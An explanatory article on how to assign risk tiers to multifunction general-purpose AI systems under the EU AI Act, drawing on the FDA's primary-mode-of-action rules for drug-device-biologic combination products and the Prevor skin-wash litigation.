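# Assigning risk tiers to general-purpose AI systems that perform many functions

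## Why is it hard to put a general-purpose AI system in one risk tier?

A risk tier is a category, in law or in a company's own rules, that determines which duties apply to an AI system. Low tiers carry few duties or none. In a high tier, the company behind the system must test it, document it and let a regulator inspect it. Some laws also have a top tier of systems that nobody may sell. The approach comes from product safety, where it works fairly well because products such as toys and lifts have settled purposes, so lawmakers can decide in advance how much care each one needs.

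A general-purpose AI system is a usable product, such as a chatbot, that serves many purposes. A function is one kind of task that the system performs for its users. One system may have a dozen functions, and a lawmaker assessing each function separately would put them in quite different tiers. To assign the whole system to one tier, someone has to decide which function should determine it.

### What the tiers do

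The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the standard example of risk tiers. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels and lists nine banned practices in the top one, including social scoring and scraping facial images to build recognition databases. High-risk systems, the second level, carry strict duties. The third level carries only transparency duties, such as a chatbot provider's duty to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. All other systems are minimal risk, which the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025) labels as not regulated.

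In *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, law professors Kaminski and Selbst count three risk tiers rather than four and compare them to a traffic light. They concede in a footnote that the comparison is limited because one AI system can fall into several categories at once.

Most of the law concerns the high-risk tier. The text appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy. The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, control the quality of the training data and keep technical documentation. Before the system goes on sale, it must also go through a conformity assessment to show that it meets the requirements.

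An AI system can become high-risk in two ways. The first is if it is a product covered by existing EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that product needs an assessment by an outside body. The second is if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard gives these as biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. After a postponement in 2026, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

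### Why the tier follows the purpose

Both routes depend on what a system is for, and hardly at all on how capable it is. The legal term for what a system is for is "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3*, an official copy of the Act's definitions, defines it as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documents.

There are decent reasons for basing the law on a system's intended purpose. Much of the harm from software depends on where people use it. A program that scores how similar two texts are is harmless in a library catalogue, but in a recruitment office it can lead to someone being turned down for a job. The conformity assessment also takes place before the sale, when there are no users to observe, so the provider's description is about the only fixed thing an assessor can check the product against. The Act defines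 a system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose, so a tester needs to know that purpose to know what to measure.

A system's intended purpose also helps determine who is responsible for it. Any use outside that purpose counts as misuse, and the provider of a high-risk system has to plan for misuse only if it is reasonably foreseeable. If another company changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, that company takes on the provider's duties.

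All of this assumes that the system has one purpose, or close to one. Kaminski and Selbst say the Act is based on a picture of AI that one actor develops and another uses for a particular end, and they find it unsurprising that this picture doesn't fit general-purpose systems. A provider that advertises an assistant for any task hasn't specified a particular purpose, and may not know what people will use it for. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, compare such models to a Swiss army knife whose uses nobody can list in advance. Use is also harder to distinguish from misuse, since very little falls outside such a broad purpose.

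The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present the system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude those uses. A vague description therefore counts against the provider. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

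Lawmakers have also begun to consider more than a system's purpose in one part of the Act. The amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), bans AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to make such material, and also any system that can foreseeably and reproducibly make it and whose provider has not put reasonable safeguards in place. An ordinary image generator can therefore fall into the banned tier because of something its provider never meant it to do.

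### Models, systems and the companies behind them

A general-purpose AI system is a product built around a general-purpose AI model, although people use the two terms interchangeably. The trained model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The system adds an interface, instructions, filters and perhaps a connection to a company's files. One model may be used in a chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital's note-taking software.

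The distinction matters because the tiers described above apply to systems, while models have a separate chapter of the Act, which lawmakers added during drafting, after the release of ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Act regulates systems according to their risks and models according to their capabilities. The stricter model rules concern systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Developers' own safety frameworks also tend to sort frontier models, those at or near the highest level of capability at the time, by what they can do. A model that reaches a capability threshold, a set level of dangerous ability, must receive stronger safeguards regardless of its intended use.

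Providers also need to be distinguished from deployers. A provider develops a system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its own work. An employer that buys a chatbot for its personnel department is a deployer, but a person who uses the same chatbot at home to plan a holiday is neither a provider nor a deployer. A start-up that licenses someone else's model and sells a recruitment tool built on it is the provider of that tool, even though it did not train the model.

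### One assistant, four functions

An ordinary AI assistant might draft email, rank job applicants, answer questions about drug doses and help with laboratory biology. If its provider sold these four functions as separate products, the AI Act would probably classify them as follows.

| Function sold alone | Likely tier | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting email | Minimal risk, perhaps with transparency duties | Not a listed use, not a regulated product |
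| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Employment is a listed area, and the European Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example |
| Answering questions about drug doses | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment; otherwise probably low | EU medical device law is among the product laws that the Act builds on |
| Helping with laboratory biology | Minimal risk, or outside the Act altogether | Not a listed area; the Act exempts systems whose sole purpose is scientific research |

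The applicant ranker is hard to keep out of the high-risk tier. The Act exempts some listed systems from that tier, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts a system that profiles people, and ranking applicants on their personal data is hard to describe as anything other than profiling. The dose function's tier is much less certain. A tool that sets an individual patient's dose looks like a medical device, while one that repeats what is printed on the packet may not be, and the classification depends heavily on how the provider describes the tool.

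Laboratory biology sits at or below the bottom of the table, even though the usual fear about AI and biology is that a model could help someone make a weapon. That would be a worse outcome than anything a badly ranked job application can cause. If the Act covers this danger at all, it does so through its rules on models, which define systemic risk to include effects on public health and public security.

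### Three rules for choosing

Now put the four functions back into one product. There are three candidate rules for what happens next.

Under the highest-risk rule, the whole system takes the tier that its riskiest function would have alone. An assistant that ranks applicants and drafts emails is high-risk because of the ranking, and the high-risk duties also cover the email drafting. To apply the rule, a regulator needs a reasonably complete list of the system's functions, or at least confidence that no riskier function is missing from it.

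The dominant-function rule gives the whole system the tier of its most important function. This takes a measure of importance, and the choice of measure can decide the result. By hours of use the assistant is probably an email tool, and so minimal risk, which leaves the ranking of applicants with no high-risk duties at all. By revenue it might be a recruitment tool. (A version of the rule uses the dominant function to choose a regulator instead of a tier, which is a different matter.)

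Under layered duties, the system as a whole has no single tier. Some duties attach to the model, however it is used, and others attach to each function or use. The provider would owe the model-level duties once. The high-risk duties would apply to the ranking function, and also to the dose function if it is a medical device, while the email function would add almost no duties. For this to work, the regulator must be able to tell where one function stops and another begins, even though all four may run on the same model through the same text box.

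The rules also give different results when a provider adds a fifth function. Under the highest-risk rule, the tier of the whole system rises only if the new function is riskier than all the existing ones. Under the dominant-function rule, the tier does not change until the new function becomes the main use, however dangerous it is. Under layered duties, the provider takes on duties for the new function, and the existing duties stay the same unless the addition changes what the model itself can do.

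### Who leads and which duties apply

People who argue about tiers often confuse the question of which authority leads oversight with the question of which duties the provider and deployer owe. Choosing the authority that receives the paperwork, investigates and imposes fines does not determine those duties.

Under the 2026 amendment to the European Union's AI Act, two AI systems in the same risk tier can have different regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has exclusive charge of a system when the same company or corporate group developed both the system and the general-purpose model underneath it. If a model developer and a start-up offer identical systems for ranking job applicants, but the start-up built its system on a licensed model, the AI Office supervises the developer's system and a national authority normally supervises the start-up's. Both systems are high-risk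 for the same reason, and their providers have the same duties. A system's provider and deployer also often have different regulators. An employer that uses the developer's system stays under national supervision unless it belongs to the developer's corporate group.

There are exceptions, including one for AI systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices. This exception refers to systems, not functions. On its face, then, if a dose function turned the assistant into a medical device, the AI Office could lose supervision of the whole assistant, including its email drafting. That one function would determine who supervises all four, while the provider's obligations for the other three would stay the same.

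The same amendment covers a system that is high-risk both as a regulated product and as a listed use. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, and that assessment includes the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. A rule can therefore use a system's main function to choose the assessment procedure and still consider every function when setting the duties. Anyone who proposes classifying a system by its main function needs to say whether that function would determine only the procedure or the duties as well.

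### The comparison with combination products

Medical regulators faced a version of this problem long before AI. In US law, a combination product contains at least two of the following: a drug, a device, and a biological product such as a vaccine or an antibody. One example is a drug-coated stent, a single object that holds an artery open and releases a drug to keep it from narrowing again. Each constituent part of a combination product would fall under its own rules if a company sold it alone.

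The assistant is similar, since it also combines functions that the law regulates separately in one product. The same two questions also arise here. The US Food and Drug Administration has to choose a lead centre, the division with primary responsibility for the product, based on the primary mode of action, which is roughly the action expected to contribute most to the intended therapeutic effect. It must also work out which requirements for drugs, devices and biological products still apply after that choice. The agency has been doing this for decades, on products whose makers often had a lot of money at stake.

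## How does the US Food and Drug Administration oversee a product that is drug, device and biologic at once?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three centres for human medical products, one each for drugs, devices and biological products. Each centre has its own specialists, and each kind of product has its own application types and rules. When a combination product includes two or three of these kinds, the FDA puts one centre in charge but still applies most of the rules for each constituent part. In AI-tiering terms, it uses a dominant-function rule to choose the regulator and layered duties for almost everything else. Risk can affect the choice of regulator only when the FDA cannot tell which function is dominant.

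The parts of a combination product don't have to form one object, as they do in a drug-coated stent. *FDA finalizes guidance on premarket review of combination products*, a news report by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, also lists a first-aid kit containing an antiseptic and a light-emitting device with a separate drug that the light activates. Each part must have a specific partner, however. An empty syringe that can deliver any drug is normally just a device, as the FDA explained in the Federal Register (2005). Once a manufacturer fills it with a drug, it becomes a combination product.

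### Finding the primary mode of action

Since 1990, section 503(g) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required the FDA to name a lead centre for each combination product according to its primary mode of action. Congress did not define the term, so for the first 15 years companies had to identify their products' primary mode of action, and recommend a centre, without an official definition. Two slightly different products could end up in different centres, which looked arbitrary to outsiders.

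The 2005 rule in the Federal Register finally defined a mode of action as the means by which a product achieves its intended therapeutic effect. The rule uses "therapeutic" broadly, to cover diagnosing, treating or preventing disease and affecting the structure or any function of the body, so a contact lens that corrects vision has a therapeutic effect.

Each constituent part contributes one mode of action, and the agency classifies it by working through the categories in a fixed order:

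1. A part has a biological mode of action if it works by means of a virus, vaccine, blood component or something similar.
2. If it does not, it has a device mode of action if it meets the legal definition of a device and does not achieve its main purposes through chemical action in the body or through being metabolised.
3. Any remaining part that meets the legal definition of a drug has a drug mode of action.

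The order of priority is necessary because the legal categories overlap. Every biological product also meets the definition of a drug or a device, and under the FDA's reading every device also meets the definition of a drug. That second overlap later came before a federal appeals court in the Genus case. Without the order, the agency would struggle to identify anything except drugs. The legal definitions also change, and not always together. Congress added proteins to the definition of a biological product in 2010, but RAPS's *Jurisdiction and Regulatory Pathway*, a textbook chapter, notes that the definition of a biological mode of action did not change to match.

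The primary mode of action is the single mode of action expected to contribute most to the product's overall intended therapeutic effects. To identify it, the FDA considers the intended use of the whole product, the intended effect of each part, how long each part contributes, and data from the sponsor (the company developing the product) and the scientific literature. The agency has to be reasonably certain of the answer, which it takes to mean that knowledgeable experts would not doubt it given the information available at the time. Companies usually ask for an assignment very early in development, when there can be little information, so the definition has to refer to what the product is expected to do.

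The draft rule, FDA's *Definition of Primary Mode of Action of a Combination Product* (2004), referred to therapeutic effects without the word "intended", which the agency added to both definitions after companies and others commented. The choice of lead centre therefore depends on the purpose the maker gives the product, much as the tier of an AI system does under the EU's AI Act. One commenter also wanted to replace "action" with "function" throughout, but the FDA declined because the statute uses "action".

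Two of the agency's examples show how the definition works. The FDA assigns the drug-eluting stent to the device centre because the stent does the main job of keeping the artery open. The drug has the secondary role of limiting the body's reaction to the stent. A drug-eluting disc is also an implant, and it slowly releases chemotherapy at the site of a tumour. The disc has a device mode of action, since a surgeon implants it and its design controls the release. But the FDA assigns it to the drug centre because the treatment is meant to prevent the tumour from coming back, and the drug does that.

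The FDA classifies the stent and the disc by which part of each produces the intended benefit to the patient, so it puts them in different categories. The two look fairly similar, and classifying them by form, or by the share of the product that is drug, could easily group them together.

### When no action is clearly primary

Some products have two independent purposes. The FDA's example is a contact lens that corrects vision and also releases a drug to treat glaucoma. A patient could take the drug some other way, and putting it in the lens only simplifies their daily routine. The agency concluded that it could not determine which action contributes more to the overall effect.

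For such cases, the 2005 rule has a two-step fallback, which remains in force under *Designated agency component* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The FDA first looks for other combination products that, as a whole, raise similar questions of safety and effectiveness. If a centre already regulates such products, the new one goes there. Otherwise, it goes to the centre with the most expertise in the product's most significant safety and effectiveness questions.

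In the example, nobody had yet submitted a product that treated both eye conditions at once. The device centre had experience with lenses and the drug centre with glaucoma drugs, but experience with the separate parts does not satisfy the first step. At the second step, the FDA judged that the hardest questions concerned the drug's characterisation, manufacture and performance in patients, while the lens raised more routine ones. It therefore assigned the product to the drug centre.

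The agency then considered an identical lens submitted later. It would also go to the drug centre, but under the first step, because the earlier lens set a precedent. Only the first product of its kind needs the second step. This makes the system predictable, though a poor first decision would also affect later products.

The 2005 rule contains 11 worked examples in all. Six of the others are below.

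| Product | What decides the assignment | Lead centre |
|---|---|---|
| Spinal fusion cage with a protein that encourages bone growth | The cage can stabilise the spine without new bone inside it, but the protein cannot do so alone | Devices |
| Chemotherapy drug with an antibody that guides it to the tumour | The drug kills the cancer cells, and the antibody makes it more effective | Drugs |
| Scaffold with the patient's own cells, to replace an organ | The cells form the tissue that does the organ's work | Biological products |
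| Implant that blocks a tumour's blood supply and releases chemotherapy | The implant alone works much better than the drug alone | Devices |
| Tampon with genetically modified bacteria to treat or prevent an infection | Fallback: the bacteria raise the harder questions | Biological products |
| Implant that stabilises the spine and releases a painkiller | Fallback: the implant's strength and wear raise the harder questions | Devices |

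In several of these examples, the agency effectively asks what would happen if one part were missing. The spinal cage is the clearest example, since the patient can have a successful operation without the bone growth that the protein encourages. This test works when there is evidence about each part on its own. It is less useful for the contact lens, because removing either part leaves a product that still does the other part's job.

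The second step of the fallback is partly a risk test. The FDA listed questions it might consider, including which component raises greater risks, whether the device has a new or complex design, whether it could fail in a way that harms patients, and whether the drug has a small margin between an effective dose and a dangerous one. But the agency also said that risk is one of several factors and does not always determine the decision. Reviewers' familiarity with a component also matters a lot. Using an old generic drug does not affect a product's primary mode of action, but it may count in the fallback because reviewers already know the drug well. A serious but well-understood danger could therefore matter less than a smaller one that nobody has studied.

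The test also has a smaller effect than the highest-risk rule for AI systems, because the hardest questions determine only who leads the review, not which duties apply.

A product can have more than one lead centre. When a commenter asked about new uses for an existing product, the FDA answered that a single product with two intended uses may go to two different centres if each use has a different primary mode of action. It promised to minimise the impact where possible. The tumour implant in the table shows how this could happen, because the agency noted that the same sort of product could be drug-led for another disease or with another drug.

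### Asking the agency to decide

A sponsor that wants a formal answer submits a request for designation to the Office of Combination Products. The FDA created this office in 2002 on instructions from Congress, and it sits outside the three centres. In the request, which can be no longer than 15 pages, the sponsor describes all the known modes of action, says which it considers most important and why, and recommends a lead centre. If the sponsor cannot tell which action is primary, it must base its recommendation on the two-step fallback.

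The office has 60 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the product automatically goes to the centre that the sponsor recommended, which gives the sponsor a good reason to make a serious recommendation. The decision is binding, and the FDA can change it only under conditions listed in the law. Sponsors sometimes challenge decisions in court, as Prevor did over the classification of its skin wash.

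The latest official counts are in FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for the 2024 fiscal year, which ended that September. The office received 48 requests. It found that 34 had too little information to file, sponsors withdrew five, and the office decided the other nine. It also decided two requests from the previous year. It issued all 11 decisions within 60 days, with an average of 59 days and a median of 60.

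That is a perfect record, but only for requests that reached review. About seven in ten did not, and according to the FDA many requests go through several rounds of checks before the office accepts them, so sponsors can wait much longer than two months. The office does help sponsors work out what is missing from their requests.

Of the 11 decisions, four concerned device-drug combinations and one concerned a product that was a drug, device and biological product at once. The other six found that the product was not a combination.

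Sponsors can also ask for an informal opinion through a pre-request for designation. This process allows more discussion and longer submissions, but the answer is not binding and has no statutory deadline. The office completed 39 of these assessments in the same year, 74% of them within its own 60-day goal. Of the 28 that concerned combination products, it pointed 21 towards the drug centre, six towards the device centre and one towards the biologics centre.

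| Fiscal year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal decisions on combination products | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Formal decisions on other products | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Informal assessments | 79 | 46 | 49 | 60 | 39 |
| New applications for combination products | 557 | 596 | 674 | 735 | 645 |
| Consultations between centres | 1,146 | 1,202 | 1,149 | 1,199 | 1,162 |

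(The fall in applications in 2024 is at least partly a change in counting, since the FDA stopped including emergency and compassionate use for single patients.)

The FDA received 645 new applications for combination products in 2024, over half of them for permission to start trials in people, and made five formal decisions about which of its centres should lead the review of a product. Most companies evidently know which centre to apply to without asking. Prefilled syringes and similar delivery systems are the most common type, and their assignment has been settled since at least 1991, when an agreement between the drug and device centres gave the drug centre those devices whose main purpose is to deliver the drug inside them.

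### What the assignment does not decide

During the 2005 rulemaking, one commenter argued that the primary mode of action should determine a product's legal requirements as well as its lead centre. The FDA disagreed, explaining that the 1990 law determines who regulates a combination product but not which legal authorities they must use (Federal Register, comment 11). When asked whether the primary mode of action also determined those authorities and how much the centres collaborate, the agency answered that the primary mode of action determines "assignment only" (comment 12).

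This narrow reading of the law has large consequences. If the primary mode of action determined all the rules that applied, a company with a drug-led product could ignore the device rules, however complicated its device was. Companies would then have a strong incentive to design or describe their products to fit the category with the lighter rules. That incentive is weaker if every constituent part brings its own duties.

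The FDA also kept the right to ask for either a single application for the whole product or separate ones, such as a licence application for the biological part and an approval application for the device. In practice, one application has become the norm.

Congress revised the system in 2016 through section 3038 of the 21st Century Cures Act. The amendment defined the primary mode of action in the statute and required the FDA to review a combination product under a single application whenever appropriate. The agency may not classify a product's primary mode of action as that of a drug or biologic solely because the product has some chemical action in the body. A sponsor that disagrees with a decision can demand a scientific rationale and propose studies of how much the chemical action matters. The Office of Combination Products must also ensure that sponsors get consistent feedback when several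 centres are involved.

Under FDA guidance from January 2022, the lead centre is the sponsor's main point of contact, and there is usually one application. RAPS reports that the primary mode of action also determines the type of application. A drug-led product normally needs a new drug application, or the shorter version for generics. A biologic-led product needs a biologics licence application. A device-led product may go through premarket approval or an easier route such as a 510(k) submission, in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

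A product's dominant action now usually decides the form of its application as well as its assignment to an FDA center. The FDA's review deadlines depend on that form. To keep this from weakening the review, the guidance requires a single application to allow an evaluation of each part substantially similar to the one it would get under a separate application. An application for a drug-led product that contains a device must therefore include engineering, biocompatibility and performance data for the device. Companies that sell products separately but label them for use together can generally still file separate applications.

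### How the centres consult one another

A drug reviewer may not know much about needles, so the lead centre asks another centre for help. The FDA expects this in most combination product reviews. The device centre gets questions about engineering, the performance of delivery devices, and whether materials are safe in contact with the body. The drug centre gets questions about chemistry, manufacturing, toxicology and clinical evidence. For the spinal implant with a painkiller, the device centre leads and consults or collaborates with the drug centre on the painkiller.

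The lead centre sends requests under a common written procedure that the FDA introduced in 2002 and updated in 2018. The Office of Combination Products checks that each request is complete, has gone to the right people and leaves them enough time to answer. The office can step in when a review runs late, but the centres remain responsible for the day-to-day review of the product.

The FDA's centres held 1,162 of these consultations in the 2024 fiscal year. The drug centre consulted the device centre in 704 of them, and the device centre consulted the drug centre in 346. The biologics centre made 95 requests and received only 16. Consultation is routine and has stayed at about the same level for five years. The figures do not show what share of products led to a consultation, because one application can lead to several and the counts include questions about changes to existing products and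 about products already on the market.

The FDA commissioned an evaluation of the system from Eastern Research Group, a consultancy. The evaluation was generally positive but found room for improvement in communication and technology, according to RAPS's *Combination products*. FDA's *Office of Combination Products (OCP) Performance Dashboards* reports that sponsors made no formal complaints about the timeliness of reviews in the 2024 fiscal year, though the office credits this partly to resolving problems informally.

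### Manufacturing rules for every part

The clearest example of layered duties is Part 4 of the FDA's regulations, which covers manufacturing quality and safety reporting. The eCFR's *Regulation of Combination Products* (2013) contains the version in force in August 2026. Whichever FDA centre has the lead, the product must meet the manufacturing rules for each type of component it contains. The drug rules apply if it contains a drug, and the device rules, which now incorporate the international quality standard ISO 13485, apply if it contains a device. If it contains a biological product, the rules that would apply to that product on its own apply as well.

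Running two complete quality systems would involve a lot of duplication, since both sets of rules cover areas such as staff training and record-keeping. If a product's parts form a single object or come in one package, Part 4 therefore lets the manufacturer build its system around either the drug rules or the device rules and then add specific items from the other set.

| Basis of the system | What the manufacturer must add |
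|---|---|
| Drug rules | Management responsibility; design and development, including risk management; purchasing; complaints, data analysis and improvement; installation; servicing |
| Device rules | Testing of components and containers; yield calculations; tamper-evident packaging for non-prescription drugs; expiry dates; testing before release; stability testing; special tests, such as those for sterility; reserve samples |

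The manufacturer chooses the basis, and the choice does not have to match the lead centre. A drug company will usually keep the system it has, and so will a device company. (Medical gases have a slightly different list.)

A company that makes a product combining a drug, a device and a biologic can start from either the drug or the device manufacturing rules and add the listed items from the other set, but it must also meet all the manufacturing rules that would apply to the biologic on its own. This option is available only once different types of part are in the same factory. A plant that makes only the syringes, or only the drug, must follow the complete rules for that type of part.

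The rules for drugs, devices and biologics generally supplement rather than replace one another. When two conflict, the one that applies most specifically to the constituent part in question prevails.

### A prefilled syringe, step by step

FDA guidance on manufacturing gives the example of a company that already sells a drug and wants to sell it in a prefilled syringe. The company will buy standard syringe parts from a supplier, then assemble, fill and package the syringes in its own factory. The guidance predates the current device rules, so its section numbers are out of date, but the subjects it covers closely match those in the current rules.

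The factory already follows the drug rules, so the company continues to follow them and adds the required items from the device rules. Senior managers have to review the quality policy and make clear who is responsible for carrying it out. The requirements for installation and servicing don't apply, because a syringe needs neither.

Most of the new work is in design. The company has to list what the syringe must do and turn each requirement into a specification. The smallest and largest doses determine the syringe's dimensions and markings. The thickness of the liquid and the injection speed determine the needle's width. If the people using it have little medical training, the instructions have to be simple enough for them.

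The company may be able to rely on many of the supplier's existing design records for the syringe. It can then concentrate on what is new, such as whether the syringe can store this drug safely and whether contact with the drug impairs the syringe. It also has to test whether the filled product delivers the right dose every time and survives shipping, and whether the expected users can follow the instructions.

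These questions concern how the drug and the syringe affect each other, so the company could not answer them by checking each part separately. The duties in Part 4 start from the constituent parts, but the design rules apply to the combination. If the company later changes either part, it must check the combination again. For example, if it alters the drug's formula, it must check that the syringe still works, and if it changes a material that touches the drug, it must check that the product will still last until its expiry date.

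The purchasing rules extend this to the supplier. If the material of the barrel or plunger is critical, the contract should require the supplier to tell the company before changing it. In one of the guidance's examples, customers complain about holes in the sterile packaging. An investigation finds that the supplier has altered a component, leaving a sharp edge that damages the pouch during shipping. The company must then get the edge removed or find another supplier. It must also tighten its checks and repeat the relevant tests.

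The drug rules still apply in full. The company must test each batch before release and keep reserve samples, generally of the whole filled syringe. It must also track how much of the drug it loses in production. These losses can reveal device problems, because when the company discards a syringe with a faulty needle, it also loses the drug inside.

The product's physical form affects which rules apply to each part. The sterility testing rule for drugs covers the finished prefilled syringe as well as the drug. If the company instead packed a vial of vaccine and an empty syringe in one box, that rule would cover only the vial, and other rules would cover the syringe's sterility.

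### Reporting problems after approval

Part 4 applies the same approach to safety reports, but a company that holds the approval for a whole combination product has some duties that depend on the type of application and others that depend on the constituent parts.

The prefilled syringe is approved as a drug, so its maker follows the reporting rules for drugs. It must report certain serious side effects within 15 days of learning about them and send "field alerts" about quality problems in batches already on the market. Because the product contains a device, the maker must also report malfunctions and certain corrections or removals, and has five days to report the most urgent device problems. Its periodic drug safety reports must summarise and analyse the five-day and malfunction reports. One event can trigger several of these requirements, but a single report is enough if it has all the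 required information, is submitted by the required route and meets the deadlines.

The duties can extend beyond the product. In an example from the FDA, a company sells a prefilled syringe with a needle safety device in the United States and the same device with a different drug abroad. A malfunction of the foreign product can be relevant to the American one.

The product's dominant action also has some influence on reporting duties. Under the eCFR, if a combination product is device-led and therefore approved through a device application, the company must report the same serious side effects but has 30 days instead of 15 to do so.

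Different companies may hold the approvals for the parts of a combination product. Each company then reports on its own part under the rules for its type of application. If one learns of a death, serious injury or other adverse event linked to the use of the combination product, it must tell the other within five calendar days.

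## Where has assignment by primary mode of action failed?

The FDA has to classify each part of a combination product as a drug, a device or a biological product before it can decide which part matters most. The two best-documented failures, the Prevor and Genus cases, happened during this classification. Other problems arise later, when the lead centre needs help from a centre that has its own work to do. Companies also have money at stake throughout, which affects how they describe their products. The strongest evidence against using the primary mode of action would be cases where the FDA picked the wrong lead centre, but there is surprisingly little evidence of such cases.

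### Three rulings on a skin wash

Diphoterine Skin Wash is a spray for workers who have splashed themselves with acid or alkali. Its pressurised canister holds a liquid that is about 96% water and 4% diphoterine, which binds to and neutralises acids and bases. Its French maker, Prevor, had sold it as a medical device outside the United States since 1996. In August 2009, Prevor asked the FDA to confirm that it was a device in the United States too.

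Prevor argued that the spray works mainly by rinsing, attributing about 90% of the effect to physical washing and about 10% to chemical neutralisation. The split mattered because a product cannot be a device under US law if it achieves its "primary intended purposes" through chemical action in or on the body. The canister was clearly a device. If the liquid was also a device, the whole spray was a device, because two devices together do not make a combination product. If the liquid was a drug, the spray was a combination product and the drug centre would probably lead the review.

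In its reply that October, the Office of Combination Products found that the liquid had two primary purposes, washing chemicals off the skin and neutralising them, and that it achieved these "at least in part" through chemical action. The office therefore classified the liquid as a drug and gave the drug centre the lead. A second FDA office upheld the decision in April 2011, reasoning that a product cannot be a device if any of its primary purposes depends "even in part" on chemical action.

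Prevor sued and won in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. In *Prevor v. Food and Drug Administration* (2012), Judge Rosemary Collyer found that the FDA had stretched the law by treating every purpose of the liquid as a primary one and any chemical contribution to a purpose as achieving that purpose. On that reading, even a trace of chemical action could stop a product from being a device. The FDA insisted that it would still make room for trivial effects, but it gave no reasoned basis for doing so. It also could not cite any earlier case in which it had used the "even in part" test.

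The judge was also troubled by the FDA's treatment of a similar product, Reactive Skin Decontamination Lotion, which comes with a sponge and removes or neutralises chemicals on the skin. The FDA regulated it as a combination product led by its device part. The agency said that the sponge scrubs chemicals off, while Prevor's canister only delivers the liquid that acts on them. The judge called this "a most ephemeral distinction", because the force of the spray also helps wash chemicals away. She sent the case back but left the FDA free to reach the same result for better reasons.

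In May 2013 the FDA reached the same result. It said it had previously confused how the product works with what the product is for. The liquid's only purpose, it now said, was to help prevent and minimise chemical burns, and rinsing and neutralising were two ways of doing that. The agency also replaced its test, classifying the liquid as a drug because its chemical action "meaningfully contributes" to its purpose.

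Prevor sued again. In *Prevor v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2014), Judge Collyer of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted the single purpose, largely because Prevor had stated it in its request. She also accepted the FDA's new explanation of how the spray differed from the lotion. But she rejected the new test, because to achieve a purpose is to accomplish it, and an action can contribute a great deal to a purpose without accomplishing it. The law's history supported her reading. Until 1990, the device definition excluded products that achieved "any" of their principal purposes through chemical action. Congress then removed that word, which narrowed the exclusion.

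The judge added in a footnote that, to classify a product as a drug, the FDA must show more than that the product would not work as claimed without its chemistry. The agency can still compare the parts of a spinal implant by asking what would happen if one were missing, but the answer alone cannot determine whether a part is a drug.

Prevor wanted the judge to declare the spray a device herself. She sent the case back to the FDA a second time instead, because declaring it a device would have meant overruling its scientists.

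In the third decision, *Diphoterine Skin Wash, Request for Designation* (13 January 2015), FDA adopted the judge's reading of "achieves" but still concluded that the liquid was a drug.

| FDA decision | Purpose of the liquid | Test for chemical action | Response of the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2009, upheld April 2011 | Washing chemicals off and neutralising them | Achieves a purpose "even in part" | Rejected in 2012 |
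| May 2013 | Preventing and minimising burns | "Meaningfully contributes" to the purpose | Accepted the purpose and rejected the test in 2014 |
| January 2015 | Preventing and minimising burns | "Achieves", meaning accomplishes, the purpose | The FDA took this test from the 2014 ruling |

### What the evidence on the skin wash showed

The FDA had not yet reviewed whether the spray prevented burns, so it had to decide how the spray would do so if it worked.

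The agency reasoned that acids and alkalis damage skin mainly through chemical reactions that destroy proteins and fats, so a liquid that neutralised them on contact would stop the damage at its source. It then compared the spray with a portable emergency shower, which under industry standards must deliver 20 gallons of water a minute for 15 minutes, or 300 gallons in all. Prevor's largest canister held just over one gallon, and the smallest held less than half a cup. If so little liquid could prevent a burn, rinsing was unlikely to be the main reason.

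Two similar animal studies gave more direct evidence. As the FDA described them, researchers burned 20 rats with hydrochloric acid and divided them into groups of five. They left one group unrinsed and rinsed the others with salt water, calcium gluconate or diphoterine solution, all at the same rate. After a week, the diphoterine group had healed best. The groups were small, but the design suits the question because the three liquids had much the same rinsing effect but differed chemically.

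Prevor relied on two beaker experiments. In the first, the company filled a small beaker with strong alkali, added liquid a little at a time and let the mixture overflow. Lowering the pH from 14 to 9 took 68 ml of diphoterine solution, compared with 149 ml of water. In the second, the company kept all the liquid and needed 2,250 ml of the solution. Prevor argued that the 33-fold difference showed how much of the fall in pH came from physical displacement.

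The FDA focused on the comparison with water instead. In the first experiment, matching the solution's effect took more than twice as much water. In the second, it would have taken 1,000 litres, over 400 times as much, by Prevor's own calculation. Lowering the pH by five points with water means diluting the alkali about 100,000 times. The agency called the 90% figure "wholly unsupported".

The FDA's argument is stronger. But neither experiment could measure how much a spray rinses off a person's skin, as the agency pointed out, so nobody had a reliable figure for the split. The FDA did not offer one, and the 2014 ruling did not require one.

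Once the liquid was classified as a drug, choosing the lead centre was easy, because the drug prevents the burn and the canister helps deliver the drug. The FDA also explained that the primary mode of action is determined by comparing a product's parts, not its chemical and physical effects. Even if rinsing had provided most of the benefit, a liquid classified as a drug would have had only a drug mode of action. This makes the test simpler, but it also means that the first classification can decide almost everything that follows.

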